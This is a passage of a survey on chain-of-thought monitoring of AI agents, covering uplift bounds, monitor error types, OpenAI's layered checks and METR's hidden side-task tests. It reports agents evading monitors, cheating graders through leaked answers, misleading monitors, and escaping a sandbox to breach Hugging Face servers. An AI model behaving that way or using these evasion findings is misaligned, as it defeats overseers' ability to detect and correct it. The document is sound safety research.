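A *prompt-only monitor* sees X, a *CoT monitor* sees X and Z, and an *output monitor* sees X and O. The ideal version of each knows all the relevant probabilities and picks the likeliest value of Y. *Uplift*, written δ, is the accuracy of the ideal CoT monitor minus that of the ideal prompt-only monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that

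0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

The term I(Y;Z|X) is the *conditional mutual information* between the property Y and the reasoning Z, given the prompt X. It is the average amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. It is zero if, for any given prompt, good and bad runs are equally likely to produce each chain of thought. The formula measures information in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

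The proof compares the probabilities that a monitor assigns to each value of Y before and after reading Z. Accuracy can rise only as much as these probabilities change, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that change by the amount of information Z adds about Y. Anwar and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes for all values of Y, but the probability of any single value can change by at most half of that total. The bound can therefore be halved, to √(I(Y;Z|X)/2).

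In the earlier example, the incriminating sentence appears in 60% of bad runs and 5% of innocent ones. If half of all runs are bad and the prompt gives no clue about which, the prompt-only monitor is right 50% of the time and the CoT monitor 77.5%, an uplift of 27.5 percentage points. The reasoning carries 0.195 nats of information about whether a run is bad. With that much information, the uplift can be at most 62 points under the original bound and 31 under the halved bound.

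If only 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, the sentence raises the probability of misbehaviour from 0.1% to about 1.2%, so "innocent" is still the better guess for every run. Both ideal monitors are right 99.9% of the time, and the uplift is zero. Yet a reviewer who can read only a few transcripts should still start with those that contain the sentence. Uplift doesn't measure this benefit because it is based on plain accuracy, which has the same flaw. A developer looking for rare sabotage would learn more from the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate.

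Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a CoT monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. If a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt, there is one bit to learn. An accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. Reasoning that only hints at misbehaviour can therefore help a monitor do better than guessing, but a highly reliable monitor needs reasoning that removes nearly all the uncertainty.

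### Reasoning that predicts the output but not the property

A chain of thought can say a lot about what the agent will produce and nothing about whether it will be harmful. The information that reasoning carries about the output splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The first part is information about the property, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Uplift requires the first part to be positive, but the total can be large even when the first part is zero.

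An agent might write sorting programs with one of two algorithms, using each half the time, and independently add a security hole to half of the programs. If it mentions only the algorithm in its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell which algorithm to expect, which is one bit of information about the output, but gains no information about the hole, because the hole is equally likely with either algorithm.

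Anwar and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a chain of thought correctly describes a recursive algorithm, one that calls itself. The program could still crash from a stack overflow, which happens when it runs out of the memory set aside for such calls. Whether it crashes depends on a detail the agent decides only when it writes the code, such as whether each call copies a large table.

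Even when a task requires a chain of thought, that reasoning may be unrelated to the property the monitor is checking. Anwar and colleagues expect reasoning to help most with broad properties, such as whether the output will contain any code, and least with details that models rarely write down.

### Why the output may not be enough

In this theory, an ideal output monitor is always at least as accurate as an ideal CoT monitor. The property being monitored depends on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that sees both gains nothing from also reading the chain of thought. An ideal CoT monitor has to estimate the output, and its accuracy is lower by at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)), where I(Y;O|X,Z) measures how much the output reveals about the property beyond what the prompt and the reasoning reveal.

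In the example of the incriminating sentence, the agent's reasoning was more informative than its actions because the actions did not show whether a run was bad. This can happen when the record of actions is incomplete or when the question is about the agent's motives. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory covers properties of the reasoning process or of the model itself, such as whether the model has recognised a test.

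Even when the output settles the question, a real monitor may find the answer more easily in the reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 post gives the example of a person checking more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more capable programmer. The code may contain all the evidence of a cheat, but a sentence in the reasoning that describes the cheat is far easier to find. Anwar and colleagues describe this as a difference in *usable* information, meaning information that a monitor of limited ability can extract. They cite two studies from 2025 in which CoT monitors outperformed output monitors.

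Similarly, an ideal monitor that reads both the chain of thought and the activations is at least as accurate as one that reads only the chain of thought. Its advantage is limited by how much information about the property the activations add to the prompt and the text. A real probe may extract only part of this information.

### Misreading the reasoning and misjudging the behaviour

Real CoT monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons, according to Anwar and colleagues. They treat a monitor's task as having two steps, predicting from the reasoning what the agent will do and then judging whether that behaviour has the property. The *information gap* is the error in the first step, and the *elicitation error* is the error in the second. Both are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an estimated set of probabilities is from the true one. Together they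 limit the loss of accuracy:

shortfall from the ideal CoT monitor ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

A monitor that can't read French has a large information gap when an agent reasons in French. Anwar and colleagues saw a subtler case in an experiment that rewarded an agent for both solving equations and misleading its monitor. In some runs, the agent wrote mistakes into its working and ignored them when it gave its answer. The monitor had all the text but misunderstood how the agent would use it, so it relied on the mistakes and predicted a wrong answer.

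Elicitation error can occur even when a monitor sees everything. In one of Li and colleagues' code reviews, a model claimed that null characters (which mark the end of a piece of text) could make a program reserve too little memory and overwrite other data. The claim was wrong because the function that measured the text and the functions that copied it all stopped at the same null character. The jury of models had both the model's answer and a reference answer, but it unanimously accepted the analysis. Since the jury didn't have to predict the model's output, its error was one of judgement.

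The two errors have different remedies. A developer can narrow the information gap by choosing a monitor that resembles the agent or by training it on examples of the agent's reasoning and outputs. In theory, the gap disappears if the monitor uses the agent's own model to predict the output. This is less reassuring when the agent is untrusted, because a copy of the agent would do part of the monitoring. A more capable monitor, more time to think or clearer instructions may reduce elicitation error.

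Clearer instructions do not always make a jury more accurate. In a test by Li and colleagues, the jury at first labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. They then tried a stricter rubric that required the jury to quote code as evidence for each condition of a security hole. With this rubric the jury labelled almost no analysis correct, so it now rejected correct analyses instead of accepting incorrect ones. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, which suggests the evidence was usable.

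Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, citing 2025 research that found models had little ability to encode their reasoning. This could change if newer models gain more control over what they write.

### Checking the argument or only the answer

A monitor that receives the reasoning may still base its verdict on something else it can see. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports on an "observability ladder" evaluation by Algaba and colleagues (2026), which tested how well readers could predict whether a model's answer was correct. The value of adding reasoning summaries and traces depended substantially on whether the reader could see the prompt and on how capable the reader was.

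Uplift suggests one reason why the prompt matters. When a reader can't see the prompt, a summary may help simply by revealing what the question was about, and that help disappears once the reader can see the question. Yeadon and colleagues add that a reader might predict correctness from the question's difficulty without evaluating the reasoning.

Their own experiment kept the reasoning fixed and varied what else the monitor knew. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The last group resembles reward hacking because the result looks acceptable and only the process is wrong.

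Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. Giving them the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. Their catch rate rose by 29.9 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. It fell by 8.3 points for faulty solutions with right answers, but there were only 24 of these, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. Having the correct answer helped the monitors spot wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them check reasoning.

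Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false information. When the researchers told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the flag rate was 65.9 points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. When the solution was sound but the researchers told the monitors that a different, wrong answer was correct, the flag rate rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, so it had found fault with a sound argument to explain the mismatch.

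These were honest mistakes in physics, and a monitor might handle an agent's stated plan to cheat quite differently. Still, the result suggests that when a monitor has a trusted answer, a high score doesn't show that the reasoning helped. To find that out, the experimenter has to run the same monitor without the reasoning.

### How OpenAI combines views

Reading every transcript in full is expensive, so OpenAI starts with a cheap view and widens it when something looks suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) give more detail on the layered checks mentioned earlier, which the company set out on October 29, 2026. The four layers use different evidence:

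| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activations |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the context the agent had when it acted |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code in isolation |
| 3: automated investigation of sensitive workloads | The transcript compared with network logs and other system records |

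OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. It is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Suppose the probes flag 80% of bad runs and the reviewer flags 80% of the bad runs it reads. Together they catch 64% of bad runs, and the random sample raises this only to 64.8%. The sample is more useful for finding what the probes miss, since a kind of misbehaviour that recurs often will eventually appear in it.

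OpenAI sends activity from reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models and from internal use of Codex straight to the reviewer, skipping the probes. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer depends heavily on the agent's chain of thought, but the network records at layer 3, which the agent did not write, can be used to check its account.

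OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had not been running its misbehaviour monitors on those evaluations. When it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this was OpenAI's own reconstruction. The replay tested the system on a known incident, which is easier than detecting a new one, but in September the monitors also detected, within 15 minutes, that a training run was reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment.

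METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The value of the reasoning may also be falling. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warned that further declines like the one it saw in GPT-6 Astra would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

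## What happens when the agent is more capable than the monitor?

When a developer finishes its most capable model yet, all its other models are less capable than the one they would monitor. The new model could monitor copies of itself, but then the developer relies on a model whose good behaviour it cannot assume. Weaker models are also cheaper to run, so they can read many more transcripts for the same money. However, a weaker monitor may fail to understand what it reads, and a stronger agent may leave less evidence of misbehaviour for any monitor to find.

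### METR's SHUSHCAST prototype

In January 2026, METR published SHUSHCAST, a prototype test with hidden side tasks, in which it varied both the agent and the monitor. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and included several from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Some served in both roles.

The agent had six main tasks. One was to look up a vote count on Wikipedia, which takes a person about two minutes. Another was to work out the structure of a molecule, and three were to get a password out of a small language model. The longest was a machine-learning exercise that takes a person hours. The nine side tasks were mostly short, and the shortest was to count the odd numbers in a list of seven. The outcome measure was "percent uncaught", the percentage of side tasks completed without a flag, at a 5% false positive rate.

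METR first hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors. More capable monitors caught more of a given agent's side tasks, and more capable agents completed more side tasks without a given monitor catching them. METR found no convincing link between how long a side task takes a person and how easily an agent avoided detection while doing it, though 15 tasks are too few to rule one out.

### The time-horizon ratio

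METR ranked the models by time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works on them. It also averages over uneven skills. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

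One measure of the capability gap is the agent's horizon divided by the monitor's. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally capable by this measure, and a higher ratio means the agent is more capable. The table gives the ratio for a GPT-5 agent and a GPT-4o monitor, using estimates that METR (2026) made before and after it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Set of tasks | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Ratio |
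|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 138 minutes | 9.2 minutes | 15 |
| Enlarged | 214 minutes | about 5 minutes | about 43 |

With the roles reversed, the original ratio would be 1/15. METR found that when the agents' reasoning was hidden, a higher ratio went with a higher percentage uncaught. This relationship was less clear when the monitors could see the reasoning, partly because there were fewer runs.

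The ratio nearly tripled although neither model had changed, so its exact value means little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Because this correction raises both horizons, it would change their ratio by at most 15%. The new tasks changed the ratio more because they raised one horizon and lowered the other.

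Ratios between the newest models are harder to estimate. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November, but the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

A model's time horizon measures how well it does software work, but a monitor has to judge another model's work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in the November update were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a long time horizon and still be a mediocre monitor.

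### Other explanations for the trend

The correlation with the ratio does not show that only the gap between the models matters. Suppose percent uncaught rises by α each time the agent's horizon doubles and falls by β each time the monitor's horizon doubles. If α equals β, only the ratio matters, and percent uncaught stays the same when both models improve at the same pace. If α is larger, a greater share of side tasks goes uncaught with each generation, even when every agent has an equally capable monitor. Percent uncaught would correlate with the ratio in either case. To distinguish the two cases, one can check whether percent uncaught changes among evenly matched pairs as both models improve. METR plotted such pairs, with horizons within 10% of each other, but drew no conclusion from them.

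Part of the trend may reflect how often each agent completes the side task. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of each agent's completed side tasks. An agent that completes 60% of its side tasks would complete 18% undetected, and one that completes 95% would complete 28.5% undetected. Unless the comparison is limited to completed side tasks, the second agent will look stealthier even though it is only better at the task.

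Hiding the reasoning from the monitor also favoured the newer agents. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no separate reasoning, so they often discussed the side task in text that the monitor could read. GPT-5 could do the same thinking in its hidden reasoning. Some of the apparent advantage of capable agents may therefore come from having hidden reasoning. METR has suggested giving the older models a hidden scratchpad, which would test this.

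Some weak monitors failed because the transcript was too long to fit in their input. This happened in 23% of runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% with DeepSeek R1. METR gave each of these runs a suspicion score of 0, so they looked like missed detections even though the monitor had not read the transcript. Splitting long transcripts into pieces would fix this without a more capable model.

METR calls the results early-stage. Better prompts might improve both the monitors and the agents. Only a small minority of runs contained a sophisticated attempt to hide the side task, so the trends come mostly from runs without one. The measurements are also noisy. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the threshold, and the widest confidence intervals spanned about 50 percentage points.

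### What visible reasoning added

METR also measured how much access to the agent's reasoning helped the monitors when the agent was GPT-5 (with high reasoning effort) or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures are averages across the monitors and include only runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor could process the transcript.

| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Gain | Share of misses removed |
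|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (raw reasoning) | 52% | 80% | 28 points | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (summaries) | 72% | 78% | 6 points | 21% |

In the post's opening summary, METR still puts the gain for GPT-5 at over 50 points. That matches its earlier figures of 30% and 88%, which it corrected in July 2026 without updating the summary. A gain of 28 points is still large, since the monitors missed 20% of the completed side tasks instead of 48%.

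The smaller gain for Claude has at least two possible explanations. The summaries may have left out evidence that the raw reasoning contained. The monitors also caught Claude more often to begin with, which left less room to improve. If all misses are equally easy to fix, this second explanation can't fully account for the difference, because visible reasoning removed a much smaller share of the misses for Claude. But Claude's misses may be harder to fix, because once a monitor has caught the obvious cases from the actions alone, the remaining cases may be ones where the reasoning doesn't help either.

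The two agents' runs also differ because each agent completed a different set of side tasks and the monitors could process different transcripts. To find out whether the summaries were responsible, an experimenter would need to show the monitors the same Claude runs twice, once with raw reasoning and once with summaries.

### How the monitors went wrong

The errors that METR describes fall into three groups.

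Some monitors failed to notice the agent's misbehaviour. GPT-4 Turbo gave a suspicion score of 0 to an agent that had downloaded and run a tool for finding security holes, and reported that the agent had worked only on its assigned task. GPT-4o overlooked a combinatorics problem that an agent solved halfway through a machine-learning exercise. Slightly stronger monitors made this error mainly on the longer main tasks.

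Monitors often described odd behaviour correctly but judged it acceptable, and their instructions may have encouraged this. METR told them not to flag behaviour expected in the assigned task, even if it included hacking. When GPT-4o judged the security tool acceptable, the main task was to extract a password, so its judgement was poor but it was applying a rule it had been given. GPT-5 sometimes made similar errors. In one run, an agent repeatedly checked a file for a phrase unrelated to its work, which METR thinks a person would have found suspicious. The GPT-5 monitor described the agent's note-taking as ordinary record-keeping and did not mention the repeated checks.

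A monitor can miss misbehaviour because it lacks evidence. For example, an agent can count the odd numbers in a short list in its head, and if its reasoning is hidden, the monitor sees only a digit in a file of notes. As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on the more conspicuous side tasks, and the runs it missed tended to be like this one. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to catch such runs, and plans to test silent computation separately from sabotage that changes something in the agent's environment.

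As monitors improve, a larger share of their failures comes from what they cannot see rather than from missing things in plain view. This may partly explain why visible reasoning helped so much against GPT-5, though METR did not break the gain down by type of error.

### Larger monitors and subtler errors

Size is a cruder measure of a model's ability than time horizon, but it is easy to vary within one family of models. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared three monitors from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The monitors had 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

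The agents were eight models that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat at maths. For four of them, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. For the other four, a faulty grader accepted any negative number. The experimenters identified cheating by changing the conditions. For example, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model then failed. The monitors, whose instructions did not mention either loophole, read the agents' reasoning and answers.

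Larger monitors did better against every agent, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters brought little improvement. Stronger agents' cheating was harder to detect, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better-written reasoning that makes a false justification more convincing. The largest monitor was much bigger than the agents, so detection can get harder before an agent becomes more capable than its monitor.

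These are F1 scores, which depend on the proportion of cheating answers, so some of the decline could come from differences in that proportion between agents, if there were any. The grader loophole also left little evidence of cheating in the reasoning, because an agent could solve a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A monitor of any size would probably mistake this for a slip if it didn't know the grader was faulty.

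*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of agents and monitors. Fifteen models solved problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each then judged all the solutions without seeing the correct answers. One monitor, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

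Part of this drop may come from leniency, since the monitors also accepted nearly all of the strong models' correct solutions. Good writing may have made them more likely to accept any solution, right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked the monitors for a yes-or-no verdict. Setting a separate threshold for each agent instead, as METR did, would show how much of the drop remains when the false positive rate is held constant.

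Monitors that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, but the benefit depended on the problems' difficulty. On medium problems, judging ability rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it did not improve. One cause is that monitors tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When a monitor rejected a correct solution to a hard maths problem, it had made a mistake in its own attempt 39.1% of the time.

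Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions. With either monitor, filtering the work of strong models raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points. The mistakes were honest and all the models in the study are now old, so the numbers don't apply to today's agents. But the study shows how a stronger agent can be harder to monitor even when it isn't trying to hide anything.

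### Can a weaker model follow the reasoning?

Visible reasoning helps a weak monitor only if the monitor can follow it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this by giving small models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and asking them to finish the problem from each one. *Transfer utility* is the small models' average accuracy over all the portions. It is high when the reasoning helps a weaker reader from early on, and low when the stronger model skips steps that the reader can't fill in.

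Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites, and 0 that they were unrelated). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so capable models aren't always hard to follow.

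In a second experiment, small models acted as monitors and judged whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In maths, reasoning with higher transfer utility was easier for them to judge. When the researchers inserted errors into the reasoning, the rank correlation between transfer utility and the precision of one monitor, Phi-3-Mini, was 0.90, and 0.84 after controlling for length. For errors made by the models that wrote the reasoning, the correlation was 0.87, but it fell to 0.48 after controlling for length. The result for inserted errors is more trustworthy, because precision also depends on how often the reasoning is wrong, which differs between models when the errors are their own.

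In the science questions, no positive relationship remained after accounting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can check a line of algebra but can't work out a scientific fact it never learned. If so, more explicit reasoning would help when a monitor needs to see the steps, but not when it lacks knowledge. These are correlations across 12 models, and the researchers did not test whether making one model's reasoning easier to follow makes that model easier to monitor.

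*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also gives reason to doubt a general rule. In two small models at different stages of training, monitorability in maths rose with capability for one model and fell for the other. The second model's monitorability in coding rose with capability.

### Finding a flaw in an argument

In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, some of the monitors were far less capable than the models that wrote the solutions. These are the results for five of the eight monitors when they did not have the correct answer:

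| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 52.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 79.5% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 84.4% |

The two weakest monitors did little better than chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest catch rate only because it flagged almost everything. Anthropic's Fable 5 was clearly the best, so a stronger monitor helps when the task is to check an argument. Gemini's score is harder to interpret because Gemini wrote a third of the solutions.

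The monitors sometimes correctly flagged a solution as flawed without finding the flaw. On average, the eight monitors both flagged a flawed solution and identified its first false step only 26.1% of the time. A monitor that identifies the wrong step is of little help to a person who has to act on the alarm.

When given the correct answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions that had reached a wrong answer, almost as many as the 98.8% that Fable 5 flagged. Comparing two answers takes much less ability than checking a derivation, so having the correct answer nearly closed the gap between a weak monitor and a strong one on these solutions.

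False reference answers misled even the strongest monitors. Gemini's catch rate fell from 84.1% without a reference answer to 26.8% with a false one that matched the solution, and Fable 5's fell from 83.3% to 19.2%. Across seven monitors, a monitor found the exact first error without a reference answer in 177 cases. The monitors let 55.4% of these solutions through when given the false answer, compared with 1.1% when given the true one.

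### When a stronger monitor is the remedy

A stronger monitor is the right remedy when the transcript contains the evidence but the current monitor cannot understand it. Fable 5's lead in finding flaws in physics and GPT-5's success with the more conspicuous side tasks are both examples. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no benefit from stronger monitors on the hardest problems, where even their best monitors could not work out the answer.

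Other failures come from missing instructions. Xu detected no relationship between capability and accuracy across nine monitors, but the monitors became much more accurate when told what to check. When a monitor reports a suspicious action and then excuses it, a developer can first try giving it a clearer rule about which actions the task allows. Testing the rule on old transcripts takes very little work. METR did not try this, so nobody knows how many of the excused side tasks the monitor would have caught with a better prompt.

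If the transcript does not contain the evidence, the monitor needs more information. Wang and colleagues obtained some by cutting off the agent's reasoning at various points, making it answer immediately, and measuring how early it could give an answer that earned the reward. An agent that is copying a leaked answer can do this almost from the start, however convincing its full reasoning looks. In one maths test, this method reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In the matching coding test, the method scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

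The method does not need a monitor more capable than the agent, but the developer must be able to restart the agent partway through its reasoning and score the answers automatically. It also relies on cheating being easier than doing the task properly. Using the leaked answers was easier, but sabotage may not be, because the agent may do all of the assigned work and add something harmful.

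## Must a model's reasoning reveal what it is doing?

An agent that copies a leaked answer hardly needs to reason, so its whole chain of thought can be a cover story. More difficult misbehaviour may require the agent to work out its plan in writing, in which case a monitor that reads the reasoning should find the plan there.

### The necessity argument

Korbak and colleagues gave necessity as one of two reasons to expect incriminating reasoning in a chain of thought. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

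1. A model cannot do a sufficiently hard task without written reasoning.
2. Reasoning that a task requires carries the computation behind the result.
3. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore see any misbehaviour in that computation.

The claim about hard tasks depends on the limit, described earlier, on how much a transformer can compute without writing. The model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers, so a calculation too long for one pass has to continue through the text the model writes.

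In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues used the argument to explain why models in earlier experiments often failed to mention a hint that had swayed their answers. The models could have answered those questions without reasoning, so the chain of thought may have been a *rationalisation*, a justification for an answer that the model had already computed internally. If a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, it doesn't yet have an answer to rationalise when it starts writing.

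Schulz (2025) proposes building a *safety case* on this idea, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought adds. This version is more demanding because the developer must consider whether the dangerous part needs written reasoning, not just whether the task does.

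### Needed for the task but not for the misbehaviour

A task can require reasoning even if the misbehaviour within it does not. METR's agent, for example, installs a package with a known security hole while doing its coursework. The coursework may require thousands of words of reasoning, but the agent can type one version number instead of another without any. Its reasoning could therefore be necessary for the coursework and still contain nothing about the package.

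In October 2026 Bürger and colleagues addressed this problem by distinguishing four levels of necessity. They illustrated the levels with a model that diagnoses a patient, where the monitor must determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis, and with a model that cheats on a coding task.

| Level | What requires the reasoning | Influence of age on a diagnosis | Cheating on a coding task |
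|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could name the illness immediately | The task and the cheat are both simple |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in one pass | The model has to reason to discover that the task is too hard, then uses a simple cheat |
| 2 | The answer and the monitored property | Age slightly biases many steps of the reasoning | The model considers cheating implicitly as it works, without devoting any steps to it |
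| 3.m | At least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to the property | The model has to reason about age at length | The cheat is so complex that the model has to plan it |

Anything that meets the conditions for one level also meets those for the levels above it in the table. The same kind of misbehaviour can fall at different levels. For example, a model might comply with harmful requests only during training, so that its developers see no reason to change its preferences. If it can easily tell that it is in training, it may not need to reason about that. If it has to piece the evidence together over many passes, the behaviour reaches Level 3.m.

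### Counting the influences that reasoning leaves out

Bürger and colleagues tested whether necessary reasoning discloses what influenced an answer. They gave models questions with and without a particular piece of information, called an *attribute*, and estimated how often the model gave a target answer under three conditions:

- p11: the prompt contains the attribute, and the model reasons.
- p01: the prompt lacks the attribute, and the model reasons.
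- p10: the prompt contains the attribute, and the model has to answer immediately.

The attribute must have influenced at least this share of the target answers:

R = (p11 − p01) / p11.

Epidemiologists call R the *excess fraction*. It is the same calculation as in the earlier example of a hint, and R counts as 0 if the attribute makes the target answer less likely. The *articulation rate* is the share of target answers whose reasoning uses the attribute. The monitorability score compares the two:

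M = min(1, articulation rate / R).

Suppose p11 is 0.60, p01 is 0.30 and the articulation rate is 0.10. In 1,000 runs with the attribute, 600 give the target answer, and about 300 would have done so without it. The attribute therefore influenced at least 300 of the 600, so R is 0.5. Only 60 of the 600 use the attribute in their reasoning, so M is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2. This means that at most a fifth of the influenced answers disclosed the influence in their reasoning.

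The true share could be lower, because R is a minimum. A model might rely on a certain blood test every time it sees the result, but reach the same diagnosis half the time from other evidence when the result is missing. R would be 0.5, even though the test influenced every answer.

Bürger and colleagues required p10 to be below 0.01 to establish Level 1. If the model almost never gives the target answer without reasoning, it can't have chosen that answer before it began to write.

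To meet this requirement, the questions had to be hard and have many possible answers, so that lucky guesses would be rare. In one dataset, the model had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 attributes from a patient's record. In another, it had to identify one of 48 illnesses from an interview, and in a third, it had to work out which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. A set of easier multiple-choice questions with hints served as a check. The four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Google's Gemma 4 family, had up to 31 billion parameters.

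For each question and condition, the researchers used one batch of 1,000 chains of thought to check whether the attribute changed the target answer's frequency by more than 8 percentage points, and they used a second batch to calculate the score. Using the same batch for both would have favoured attributes whose effect looked large by chance and made the scores too low.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each chain of thought used the attribute. Repeating the attribute in an opening summary of the patient's record didn't count as using it. The judge agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time in a sample from the three hard datasets.

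### Influences missing from the diagnoses

On the thyroid questions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that Qwen3-8B needed reasoning to reach, and a record field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either as an influence, so both scores were close to zero. In the interviews, the patient's sex and age also had scores well below 1. Rationalisation can't explain these failures, because the model did not have the answer before it reasoned.

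The model might still have needed its reasoning only for the rest of the diagnosis and taken the patient's sex into account at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took a chain of thought written without the attribute in the prompt. They found the earliest of 20 points after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed, then added the attribute to the prompt while keeping the reasoning and its internal activations fixed. If the model could apply the attribute separately, adding it at this point should have changed the answer about as much as including it from the start.

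It had much less effect, about 7% of the total for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. The test may underestimate what the model could do in a single pass, since new information may have less effect once the reasoning favours one diagnosis. But if the test were run earlier, the model would not have finished the work that the diagnosis requires.

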